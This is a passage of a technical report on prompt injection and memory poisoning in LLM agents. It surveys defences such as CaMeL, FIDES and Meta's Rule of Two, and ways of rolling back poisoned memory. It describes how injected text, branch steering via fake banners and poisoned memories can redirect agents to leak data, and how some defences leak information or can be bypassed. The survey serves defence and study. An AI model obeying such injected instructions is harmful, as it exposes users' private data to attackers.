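| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Some attacks reach four stages rather easily. EchoLeak needed only one email, but it counts as persistent because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and as escalating privileges, or jailbreaking, because Copilot automatically mixed the email with internal documents. By that standard, many indirect injections sent by email would reach four stages.

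The paper describes its cases as "prominent" and gives no rule for choosing them. Most are demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publicise novel attacks. A simple injection was news in 2023 but would attract little attention in 2026, so the published cases could become more elaborate even if criminals' attacks stayed the same. We therefore can't infer from the 22 cases that 61% of all attacks on AI applications have four or more stages.

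They are also weak evidence of a trend. The share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the latest period, but if two more of the twelve cases from 2024 had reached four stages, that year's share would have been 75%. The increase since 2023 is larger, but it starts from only three cases. It also partly reflects changes in the applications, since an attack can't persist in an assistant's memory until the assistant has one. To estimate how often attackers use these stages, researchers would need to collect cases by a fixed rule, such as by including every incident a group of companies recorded in a year, even attacks that failed early.

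## Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Morris II, EchoLeak and most of the other attacks on assistants began when a model followed instructions in text it was only meant to read. Training makes this rarer but can't rule it out, so NVIDIA tells developers to "assume prompt injection". Developers can design the application so that even if untrusted text hijacks a model, it can't control what the application does or where its data goes.

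Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce this arrangement. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such software to a reference monitor, an idea from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor checks every access to a protected resource, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify.

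These designs trade some of the agent's flexibility for security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper that Conffab quotes under the same title, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. It recommends building agents that can do only certain kinds of task.

### Labels for integrity and confidentiality

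An ordinary permission check depends on who is making a request, while information-flow control also depends on where the data behind the request came from. The application gives each value an integrity label, which records who could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how to combine these labels. If the application derives a value z from x and y, then

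ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is a value's label and ⊔, the join, gives the mildest label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, joining trusted and untrusted gives untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers, and joining two lists keeps only the people on both.

Suppose the printing contract is trusted, and the employee, the finance director and Dana may read it. An email from the printing firm is untrusted, and only the employee and the firm may read it. A summary of both is then untrusted, and only the employee may read it. The assistant couldn't send the summary to Dana, which is probably stricter than the employee would want.

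The application checks the labels against two main rules before each tool call. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, is allowed only if trusted data led to it. A message can be sent only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. The second rule wouldn't stop an injection from making the assistant send an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced an output. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. Once an assistant has read a stranger's email, all its later output is untrusted and it can't take actions that require trusted data. Developers can avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses actions.

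### Fixed plans and the two-model pattern

The simplest such design is a fixed plan, in which the model chooses its tool calls before the application fetches any outside text. If the employee asks the assistant to send Dana the last three emails, the plan has two calls, one to fetch the emails and one to send them, and an instruction hidden in an email can't add a third.

The model doesn't need to read those emails. The application can store them in a variable, and the model can refer to the variable by name when it calls the message tool. If the employee wants a summary, though, some model has to read the text. If that model also planned the task, an injection can influence any parameter the plan left open, possibly including the recipient.

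*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. To summarise an email, the controller stores it as $VAR1, gives its content to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2, without seeing the email or the summary.

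Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker may influence the choice but can't use it to pass on an instruction.

He called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also assumes that users never paste in an attacker's text.

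### CaMeL and the document for Bob

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified another weakness in the two-model pattern and addressed it with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the weakness with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

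CaMeL's privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python with these steps:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Use the quarantined model to extract the document's name and Bob's address.
3. Fetch the document with that name.
4. Send it to that address.

A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each variable's value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a security policy. Here the policy might require a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the document.

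The table shows what each design would do if an attacker could edit the notes, assuming that the fixed plan uses one model throughout.

| Attacker's change to the notes | Fixed plan | Two models | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to delete Bob's files | No effect, as the plan has no such call | No effect, as the planner never reads it | No effect, as the program has no such call |
| Replaces Bob's address | The attacker gets the document | The attacker gets the document | The interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |
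| Names a file that Bob may not read | Bob gets the file | Bob gets the file | The interpreter blocks the email, if the file's label is right |
| Names the wrong file, but one Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong file | Bob gets the wrong file | Bob gets the wrong file |

The second row shows the weakness in the two-model pattern. The privileged model correctly decides to send the document to the extracted address, but the attacker controls that address. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so it can treat the address as untrusted. But Bob's real address also came from the notes, so the user may have to approve a legitimate email. If the user had typed Bob's address in the request, it would already be trusted.

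### False values and other gaps in the guarantee

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow from data flow. Control flow is which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of values through that plan. The two-model pattern guarantees that untrusted text can't change the control flow the planner has written, but the values can still be wrong.

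A permitted action can therefore still use false information. If an attacker plants a document that falsely lists September as the printing contract's renewal date, the assistant may send that date to Dana, even though the tool, recipient and permissions are all correct. A stricter policy could also require the message's contents to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of outside emails.

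The guarantee also depends on the user's request, the planning model and the tools being free of an attacker's influence, which CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES both assume. Neither protects against a poisoned tool description or a package such as postmark-mcp. The labels must also be correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

Information can also leak through the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can stop direct flows of private data, but an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may still learn something about that data. CaMeL has a related gap, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Suppose a variable labelled public starts as "no", and the program changes it to "yes" only if a secret condition is true. If the condition is false, that line never runs and the variable stays labelled public,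 even though "no" reveals that the condition is false. One leaked bit usually matters little, but an attacker might be able to leak more by making the program repeat the step.

### Results on AgentDojo and in later tests

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office used to test model-level defences, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that use only prompts or filters, partly because the model has to write a whole program.

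FIDES plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It hides untrusted values in variables. The planning model can open a variable if it needs to, but the model's context then becomes untrusted. Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
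| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged across the four areas, label checks alone cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES did poorly on travel largely because GPT-4o handled variables badly, since OpenAI's o1 reached 68% there. CaMeL's 77% came from a newer model, o3, so these figures don't show which design is better.

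Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks on either agent, meaning that no attack broke the policy. They excluded both attacks that only altered text and actions that the policy allowed, though AgentDojo's own scoring had counted some of these as successes. They also marked a data field as untrusted whenever any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

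A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), argues that these comparisons are unfair to label-based designs. The tests of FIDES counted a task as failed if a check blocked it, the paper notes, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot make users approve most consequential actions. It therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes when it is allowed at most k approvals per task.

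Prudentia, a new agent, runs on top of FIDES. Its model is given the labels and policies and must explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37.

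The security claim on AgentDojo depends on users rejecting every malicious action they are asked to approve. This is optimistic, because testers of a coding agent approved many dangerous commands. Prudentia also stopped every attack on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where the same attacks hijacked an ordinary agent 15% to 61% of the time. But users in that test asked only for a comment or an upvote, so the agent never had to open a variable.

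CaMeL completed a much smaller share of tasks in a newer test, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which compared several defences on freshly generated attack cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% could be a single successful attack. Testing on a fixed set of attacks also makes filters look more effective than they are.

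Label-based designs have also faced few adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the reported results for these designs come almost entirely from fixed benchmarks. A dozen earlier defences had also looked strong on such benchmarks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules for that tool. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tested only one small model and one style of adaptive attack. Still, an attacker's text can't make ordinary code ignore a rule, so these designs should hold up better than filters if their rules and labels are right.

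Writing those rules takes work. Running CaMeL on the benchmark in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) required writing policies for each kind of action and deciding which fields of every tool result to trust. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers must also document the format of each tool's results, because the planner writes its program before it receives any. Developers only have to document the formats once, but someone has to keep the policies up to date.

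### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much easier to apply, because developers don't have to label individual values. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these in a session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to validate its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta.

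Meta gives an example of removing each property:

| Property removed | Agent | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A | A coding agent on a company's internal systems | It reads only data from approved authors |
| B | A research agent that browses the web | Its browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts |
| C | A travel assistant | The user confirms every booking or payment |

An agent can also change its combination during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently turn off outside communication before it accesses internal systems. Anything it read on the web could still mislead it, but it could not send private data out.

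An agent with only two of the three properties can still cause harm, although the rule's diagram labels every pair "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The research agent has no private data, but an injection could make it fill other people's websites with spam. An agent that can only read and answer could give the employee a false account number, which the employee might then pay. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam or misinformation. It also says that users may approve an action without thinking, in which case the travel assistant has all three properties.

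Meta suggests starting a new session with a fresh context window when a task needs all three properties, but poisoned long-term memory could carry untrusted text into the new session. An agent that appears to have only B and C would then have A as well.

The rule can also require more approvals than CaMeL. An email assistant usually needs all three properties, so a person would have to check every message it sends. CaMeL could send a message without asking if the user had typed the recipient's address and the recipient was allowed to read the contents. Meta expects constant approval not to suit some agents, such as those that work in the background, and is researching whether other agents could supervise them. A supervising agent that reads the same untrusted text could also be hijacked.

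### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

All these designs struggle when a user asks an agent to read something and then decide what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no fixed sequence of actions would work for all possible data. In AgentDojo, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, such as making a payment. FIDES normally blocks the payment, because an agent that obeyed the file would also obey an attacker who had edited it.

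One solution is to limit how much the planner learns from what the quarantined model reads. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails and add a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and FIDES can record that this answer contains at most one bit of untrusted information. The planner uses the answer to decide whether to create an event, and the quarantined model then fills in the details. An attacker could still get a false meeting added, but couldn't turn the answer into an instruction to delete the calendar.

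This works only if the developers or the planner can list the possible answers beforehand. For an email that contains ten unrelated jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the whole email. If the user agrees, the application relabels it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten jobs without further approval. But if the user is wrong to trust the email, its text can influence every later action. The approval screen would also have to show invisible text, or the user could endorse an instruction that only the model can read.

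Another solution is to plan for many possible situations in advance. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their planner writes a program with branches for events such as a missing button or a cookie banner, and a quarantined model identifies which situation has occurred. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Even so, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that could read the screen and replan freely.

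Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. An advertisement can imitate a cookie banner, so the quarantined model reports a banner and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker doesn't need to add an instruction, because the plan already includes clicking on banners. Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that such attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain two-model agent, close to the 94.4% against a standard one.

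A proposed system called COBRA limits the parameters and destinations of each branch before the agent starts. The branch for closing a cookie banner could, for instance, forbid moving to another site, so a fake banner couldn't send the agent to one. This suits a task such as downloading an invoice from a printing firm's website, where the right destination is known from the start. Such limits are harder to set for an agent that has to find a new printing firm, because it learns which sites it needs only by reading pages that strangers wrote.

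## Rollback and recovery after a compromise

Some attacks will get past even these designs, and the company has to repair what the attacker changed. After an ordinary break-in, it would patch the flaw, replace the passwords and restart the system. Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that these steps leave poisoned memory entries in place, so the restarted agent retrieves them and acts on them again.

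Rollback means restoring stored state to an earlier condition, or undoing selected changes, after a compromise. NVIDIA's kill chain has no recovery stage, but NVIDIA recommends tracking data throughout its life so that a company can clean up quickly.

### What a company can get back

| What the attack affected | Can the company restore it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes, by returning to an earlier turn or starting again | Anything the application saved from the removed turns |
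| Long-term memory | Yes, from a snapshot or by removing entries | Later entries based on the poisoned one |
| Document index | Yes, by deleting the planted text and rebuilding the index | The same text at its source |
| Tool configuration | Yes, by reinstalling an approved version | The attack itself, if the tool was malicious from its first version |
| Credentials | No, but it can replace them | The attacker's copy, which works until the service revokes it |
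| Model weights | Yes, if it has a clean earlier version | A backdoor, if the poison entered before that version |
| Effects in the world | Sometimes it can compensate for them | Disclosed data, and whatever people did in the meantime |

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. A supplier can refund a mistaken payment, and an employee can send a correction to colleagues who received a false renewal date. The original action still happened, and someone may already have relied on the false date.

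The company can't undo a disclosure. It can sometimes make the disclosed data useless, for example by changing a leaked password, but it can't do this with a customer's medical history.

Even a conversation can be hard to restore completely. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that an application can return its transcript to an earlier turn while the model still uses cached calculations from the removed text. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in Google's Agent Development Kit, where the filter that hid removed turns from one view didn't apply to the component that exports memory. The coding agent Cline, which they used as a control, restored its checkpoints correctly.

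Deleting a stored memory may also have no effect on a session that has already read it. In tests in *Forgetting Without Restarting (2026)*, deletion did not change the leakage rate, which stayed between 0.86 and 1.00, because the information survived in material the session had derived from the memory. After a compromise, cleaning the memory store and starting a new session is therefore safer than continuing the old one.

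### Snapshots, selective removal and replay

A full snapshot restore replaces the current state with a copy from before the attack. The company has to know when the attack began, but not which entries are poisoned. The restore also erases everything the application has learned since the copy was made.

Selective removal keeps the later entries and deletes only the poison and whatever came from it. This requires provenance records that also show what the application derived from each piece of data. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, build a graph from these records and calculate

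A₀ = ⋃ Reach(r(m)), for every m in F.

F is the set of entries known to be faulty, and r(m) is usually the step that produced entry m. Reach is the set of everything linked to that step by a recorded dependency, so an entry isn't suspect merely because it came later.

A₀ is deliberately too large, because something based on a poisoned entry may also have other support. If a note about the March renewal date cites both a poisoned memory and the contract, the method keeps the note. However, one clean source is enough to pass the check, even if it supports only part of the item. A clean source for a travel plan's destination could therefore let a false budget in the same plan survive.

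Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* (2003) presents a third approach, an email server that its operators can rewind, repair and replay. The operators first return the whole server to its state before the problem. They then fix the cause, for instance by installing a missing virus filter, and the server repeats what its users had done since that time. It can repeat their actions, such as moving a message to a folder, because it recorded them as well as the resulting changes on disk. A message that a user had already read may disappear, so the system also has to explain such differences.

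Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues presented in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), made replay more selective. It recorded how programs, files and users on a computer affected one another. Once an administrator had identified the attack, Retro rolled back the affected files and repeated only the legitimate actions that had depended on them. Retro had to be recording before the attack, and the recording slowed the computer and used disk space.

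Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* proves that selective replay can make future memory independent of the poison under four assumptions: all influence between sessions passes through recorded objects, the provenance records are complete, the operator has identified every source of the attack, and replay gives the same output for the same input. A language model may not meet the last assumption, because it can produce different outputs for the same input.

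Uyar compared recovery methods on eight chains of office tasks, using a fixed program in place of a model. When the agent stored separate memories, deleting everything derived from the poisoned content stopped the attack but also lost all the useful information the test asked for. In one case, for example, the agent had learned a useful fact about expenses from the same file as the poisoned content. Selective replay, which reran only the affected memory writes, stopped the attack and kept 75% of the useful information. A full rollback with replay did equally well but took 17 further model calls, compared with 9 for selective replay and 8 with no recovery.

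The advantage disappeared when the agent kept a rolling summary, because the method classified selective replay as unsafe and fell back to full rollback every time. Uyar also tested two of the chains with a 14-billion-parameter model. The attack continued in all six runs when no recovery was used and stopped in all six when selective replay was used. This is a small, self-published test, and Uyar gave the method the poison's location.

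### A false address found after a week

Suppose the email with a false address for Dana arrives on day 3, and the assistant saves the address. Nobody notices until day 10, when Dana asks why she hasn't received the contract. By then the assistant has written 106 more memory entries. Of these, 100 are clean and 6 derive from the false address, including a project summary and a note that the assistant sent the contract to that address. The assistant has also sent four emails to the attacker.

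The table compares ways of cleaning the memory store. The last two rows add invented complications. In one, the application failed to record the origin of two derived entries. In the other, it recorded only which sessions had used the false address, and those sessions also produced 30 of the clean entries.

| Method | Clean entries lost | Poisoned entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot from the night of day 2 | 100 | 0 |
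| Delete only the original entry | 0 | 6 |
| Remove by provenance, with complete records | 0 | 0 |
| Remove by provenance, with two links missing | 0 | 2 |
| Remove everything written in the affected sessions | 30 | 0 |

Deleting the original leaves most of the poisoned content in place. The next time the employee asks for Dana's address, the assistant may find the note about the contract and use the address in it. In Yang and colleagues' tests of Graphiti, 17.5% of the poisoned retrievals contained only newer copies, so deleting the original would not have changed them.

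Provenance does best here, though the zero in its first column does not count one possible loss. If the poisoned project summary also contains the printing firm's new price, removing the summary removes the price too. Replay could recover the price by rewriting the summary from its clean sources.

None of these methods can recall the four emails. The employee can send the contract to the real Dana and warn the printing firm that a stranger has a copy. The company can change any password the emails contained. Someone has to read all four emails to find out which of these compensating steps are needed.

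### Why restored systems become poisoned again

The later the poison is discovered, the more clean entries a snapshot restore loses. In the example, the assistant writes about 14 clean entries a day, so a restore after discovery on day 30 would lose about 386 of them. The assistant would also have had more time to send emails to the attacker.

The company may not have a clean snapshot by then. If it keeps nightly snapshots for a week, the copies available on day 10 are from the nights of days 3 to 9, and all contain the false address. Keeping some monthly copies would solve this for slow attacks, though restoring from one would lose more data. If the poison entered in the assistant's first session, no earlier clean version exists, and the company has to rebuild the memory from trusted records or start with an empty one.

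Undetected memory poisoning doesn't always fade over time. In Yang and colleagues' tests with mixed tasks, its influence declined in four of the five memory systems, but in Letta it affected about 15% of tasks both soon after the attack and more than 30 tasks later.

Even a clean restore can fail if the source hasn't changed. The attacker's email is still in the mailbox, so an assistant that processes the inbox again may save the same address within minutes. Brown and Patterson's order avoids this by putting repair before replay. Here, the repair would be quarantining the email and preferably also making the assistant look up addresses in the staff directory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents (2026)* warns that summaries, search indexes and copies derived from poisoned data can also reintroduce it after an apparent cleanup.

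An agent that replays its work from day 3 may send every email and pay every invoice a second time. *Forgetting Without Restarting* proposes simulating consequential tool calls during replay and filtering out duplicates. Wang and colleagues say that repeating such a call requires either a tool that can be reset or a compensating action. A payment service can also help by giving each payment a fixed identifier and refusing any payment it has already processed.

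Approvals granted before a restore need the same care. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, one session of a coding agent had an approved file write waiting when another session changed the file. The approved write then overwrote the newer version. In a separate test, checking the file's version just before writing blocked all 160 conflicting writes. After a restore, the safest course is to cancel every pending approval and ask again.

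### Undoing what an agent has done

Databases can cancel an unfinished transaction as if it had never begun, but an agent's work may involve several companies and take days. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long transactions in 1987. It divides the work into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gives each step a compensating action C. If the work fails after step k, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

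Cancelling steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, a company might order paper, book a van to collect it, and then find that it can't pay the deposit on a warehouse. It cancels the van first, then the paper.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting users judge a language model's action after seeing its result, with an undo for reversible actions and limits on the damage from the rest. This suits an edit to a draft, but if the agent emails a contract to a stranger, a review afterwards comes too late to prevent the disclosure.

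Later systems automate more of the work. *SagaLLM (2025)* saves each step's inputs, outputs and context, and uses a dependency graph to order compensations. *POLAR (2026)* describes STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a severity measure worsens.

These designs mainly address failures, and an attack may not look like one. When a hijacked assistant pays the wrong account, the payment succeeds and nothing triggers the compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) (2026)* criticises SagaLLM for relying on prompts to choose each compensating action and its inputs. If the model making that choice still reads the poisoned context, an attacker could also influence the repair. Developers can avoid this by writing each tool's compensating action in ordinary code beforehand.

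*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* proposes sorting actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, according to how far a later action can reverse their effects, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. It also notes that undoing one agent's work is harder once other agents have acted on the same data. If one agent orders paper and a second orders envelopes to go with it, cancelling the paper leaves the envelope order in place.

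*Always-On Agents (2026)* surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, or about 6%. *UndoBench (2026)* measures how well agents recover from faults in simulated software, but not from attacks.

### Removing poison from a trained model

A company that uses a poisoned model can go back to an earlier version or switch to another supplier. Recovery is harder for the supplier if the poison was in the pretraining data, because every later version may have inherited the backdoor. Retraining without the poisoned documents would remove their influence, but it is expensive, and the supplier first has to find those documents.

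Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch, so in principle it could remove a backdoor with less computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with relatively large amounts of computation.

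Better methods may exist by now, but a supplier shouldn't rely on unlearning to repair a model unless it tests for the particular behaviour afterwards. Ordinary further training isn't dependable either, since clean preference training deactivated one of the backdoors described earlier but hardly affected another.

### Tests of recovery against memory poisoning

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on agents cleaning their own memories. They poisoned the memories of two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, testing each with every combination of four memory systems and three models. They then asked the agents in general terms to repair their memories, without identifying the poison. Averaged over the 24 combinations, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required clean memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

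The agent's design made a large difference. With the same memory system, A-MEM, and the same model, GPT-5.5, OpenClaw repaired 93% of the poisoned stores and Hermes repaired 24%. Each combination ran each case once, and most results were judged by another model, which agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Neither limitation is large enough to explain the 69-point gap.

Wang and colleagues' method did better at keeping clean memories, retaining all of them across 150 test cases, but it started from a list of the faulty entries. It corrected the agent's answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model planned the repair. But the fault came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired store again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. One likely reason is that the method leaves a derived entry active unless it contains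 a telltale detail from the faulty one, such as a number or date. The cases also included stale and misattributed memories, so the results don't measure recovery from attacks alone.

*memorywire (2026)* reports on PurgeBench, which plants 30 malicious entries in a memory store and compares seven recovery procedures. It scores each one as

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR,

where ER is the share of poison removed, UR the share of useful memory kept, RR the resistance to the poison returning, and H the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. Wiping the whole store therefore scores zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, at 0.64, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036 because the planted facts looked plausible. No automatic procedure could remove poison embedded in a legitimate memory from a trusted source without destroying that memory. The recovery tool holds such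 entries for a person to review. The same developer built the tool and the benchmark, so the score needs independent confirmation.

| Test | What the method knew beforehand | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | That the memory might need repair | 56.1% of stores fully repaired |
| Wang and colleagues | Which entries were faulty | 85.3% of answers corrected, with the fault recurring in 26.6% of cases |
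| *memorywire* | Which sources were untrusted | A score of 0.64 out of 1 |
| Uyar | Which file contained the attack | All six live runs recovered |

Deleting a poisoned entry can work if an operator finds it before it spreads. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *MemPoison*, deleted known poison from a store and repeated the search. More than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean.

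Finding that entry is a separate task. *MemAudit (2026)* starts from an observed harmful action and ranks stored memories by how much each contributed to the action and how unusual the memory looks. Removing the highest-ranked entries substantially reduced the attack's success in two kinds of agent. The method could help the employee trace a wrong address, but only after someone has noticed the harm.

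All these tests covered memory repair, and none measured a full recovery that also involved stolen credentials, altered tools and emails already sent. For those problems, companies have to rely on ordinary incident response and on designs such as sagas that nobody has tested against a hijacked agent.

### In what order to recover

Responders should first stop data from leaving the system, because disclosed data can't be recovered. In the example, the company should turn off the assistant's email tool and its access to outside addresses before investigating. It should also pause scheduled tasks and cancel pending approvals. It shouldn't wipe the memory yet, because the poisoned entries and logs may be the only evidence of what the attacker did.

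Next, the company should revoke every credential the assistant could have exposed. An attacker's copy of a token works until the service rejects it, so deleting the token from the assistant's settings is not enough. Someone should also try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, because Cline deleted the wrong token after its flaw became public. A later restore could bring back old passwords or permissions, so these need the same check.

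Once the attacker is cut off, the company can look for the source. It needs to know which email or document introduced the poison, when the assistant first read it, and which other users or agents received it. The date of that first reading determines which snapshots are safe. The company then quarantines the source and any copies in the document index.

Restoring is worthwhile only after that. If the provenance records are good, the company can remove the original malicious entry and everything derived from it, then rebuild any useful summaries from clean sources. If they aren't, the company can restore the last snapshot from before the attack and add back the most valuable later entries after checking them by hand. It should reinstall any tool the agent could have changed. During this stage, it can also use an account the assistant doesn't control to send corrections and request refunds.

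The last step is to test the assistant before reconnecting it. A tester should set the email tool to record messages without sending them, ask the assistant to email Dana, and check the recipient. The tester should repeat this in several new sessions with different wording, because a fault can return after one correct answer. The tester should also ask about a few ordinary facts, such as the contract's renewal date, to check whether the cleanup removed something the employee still needs.
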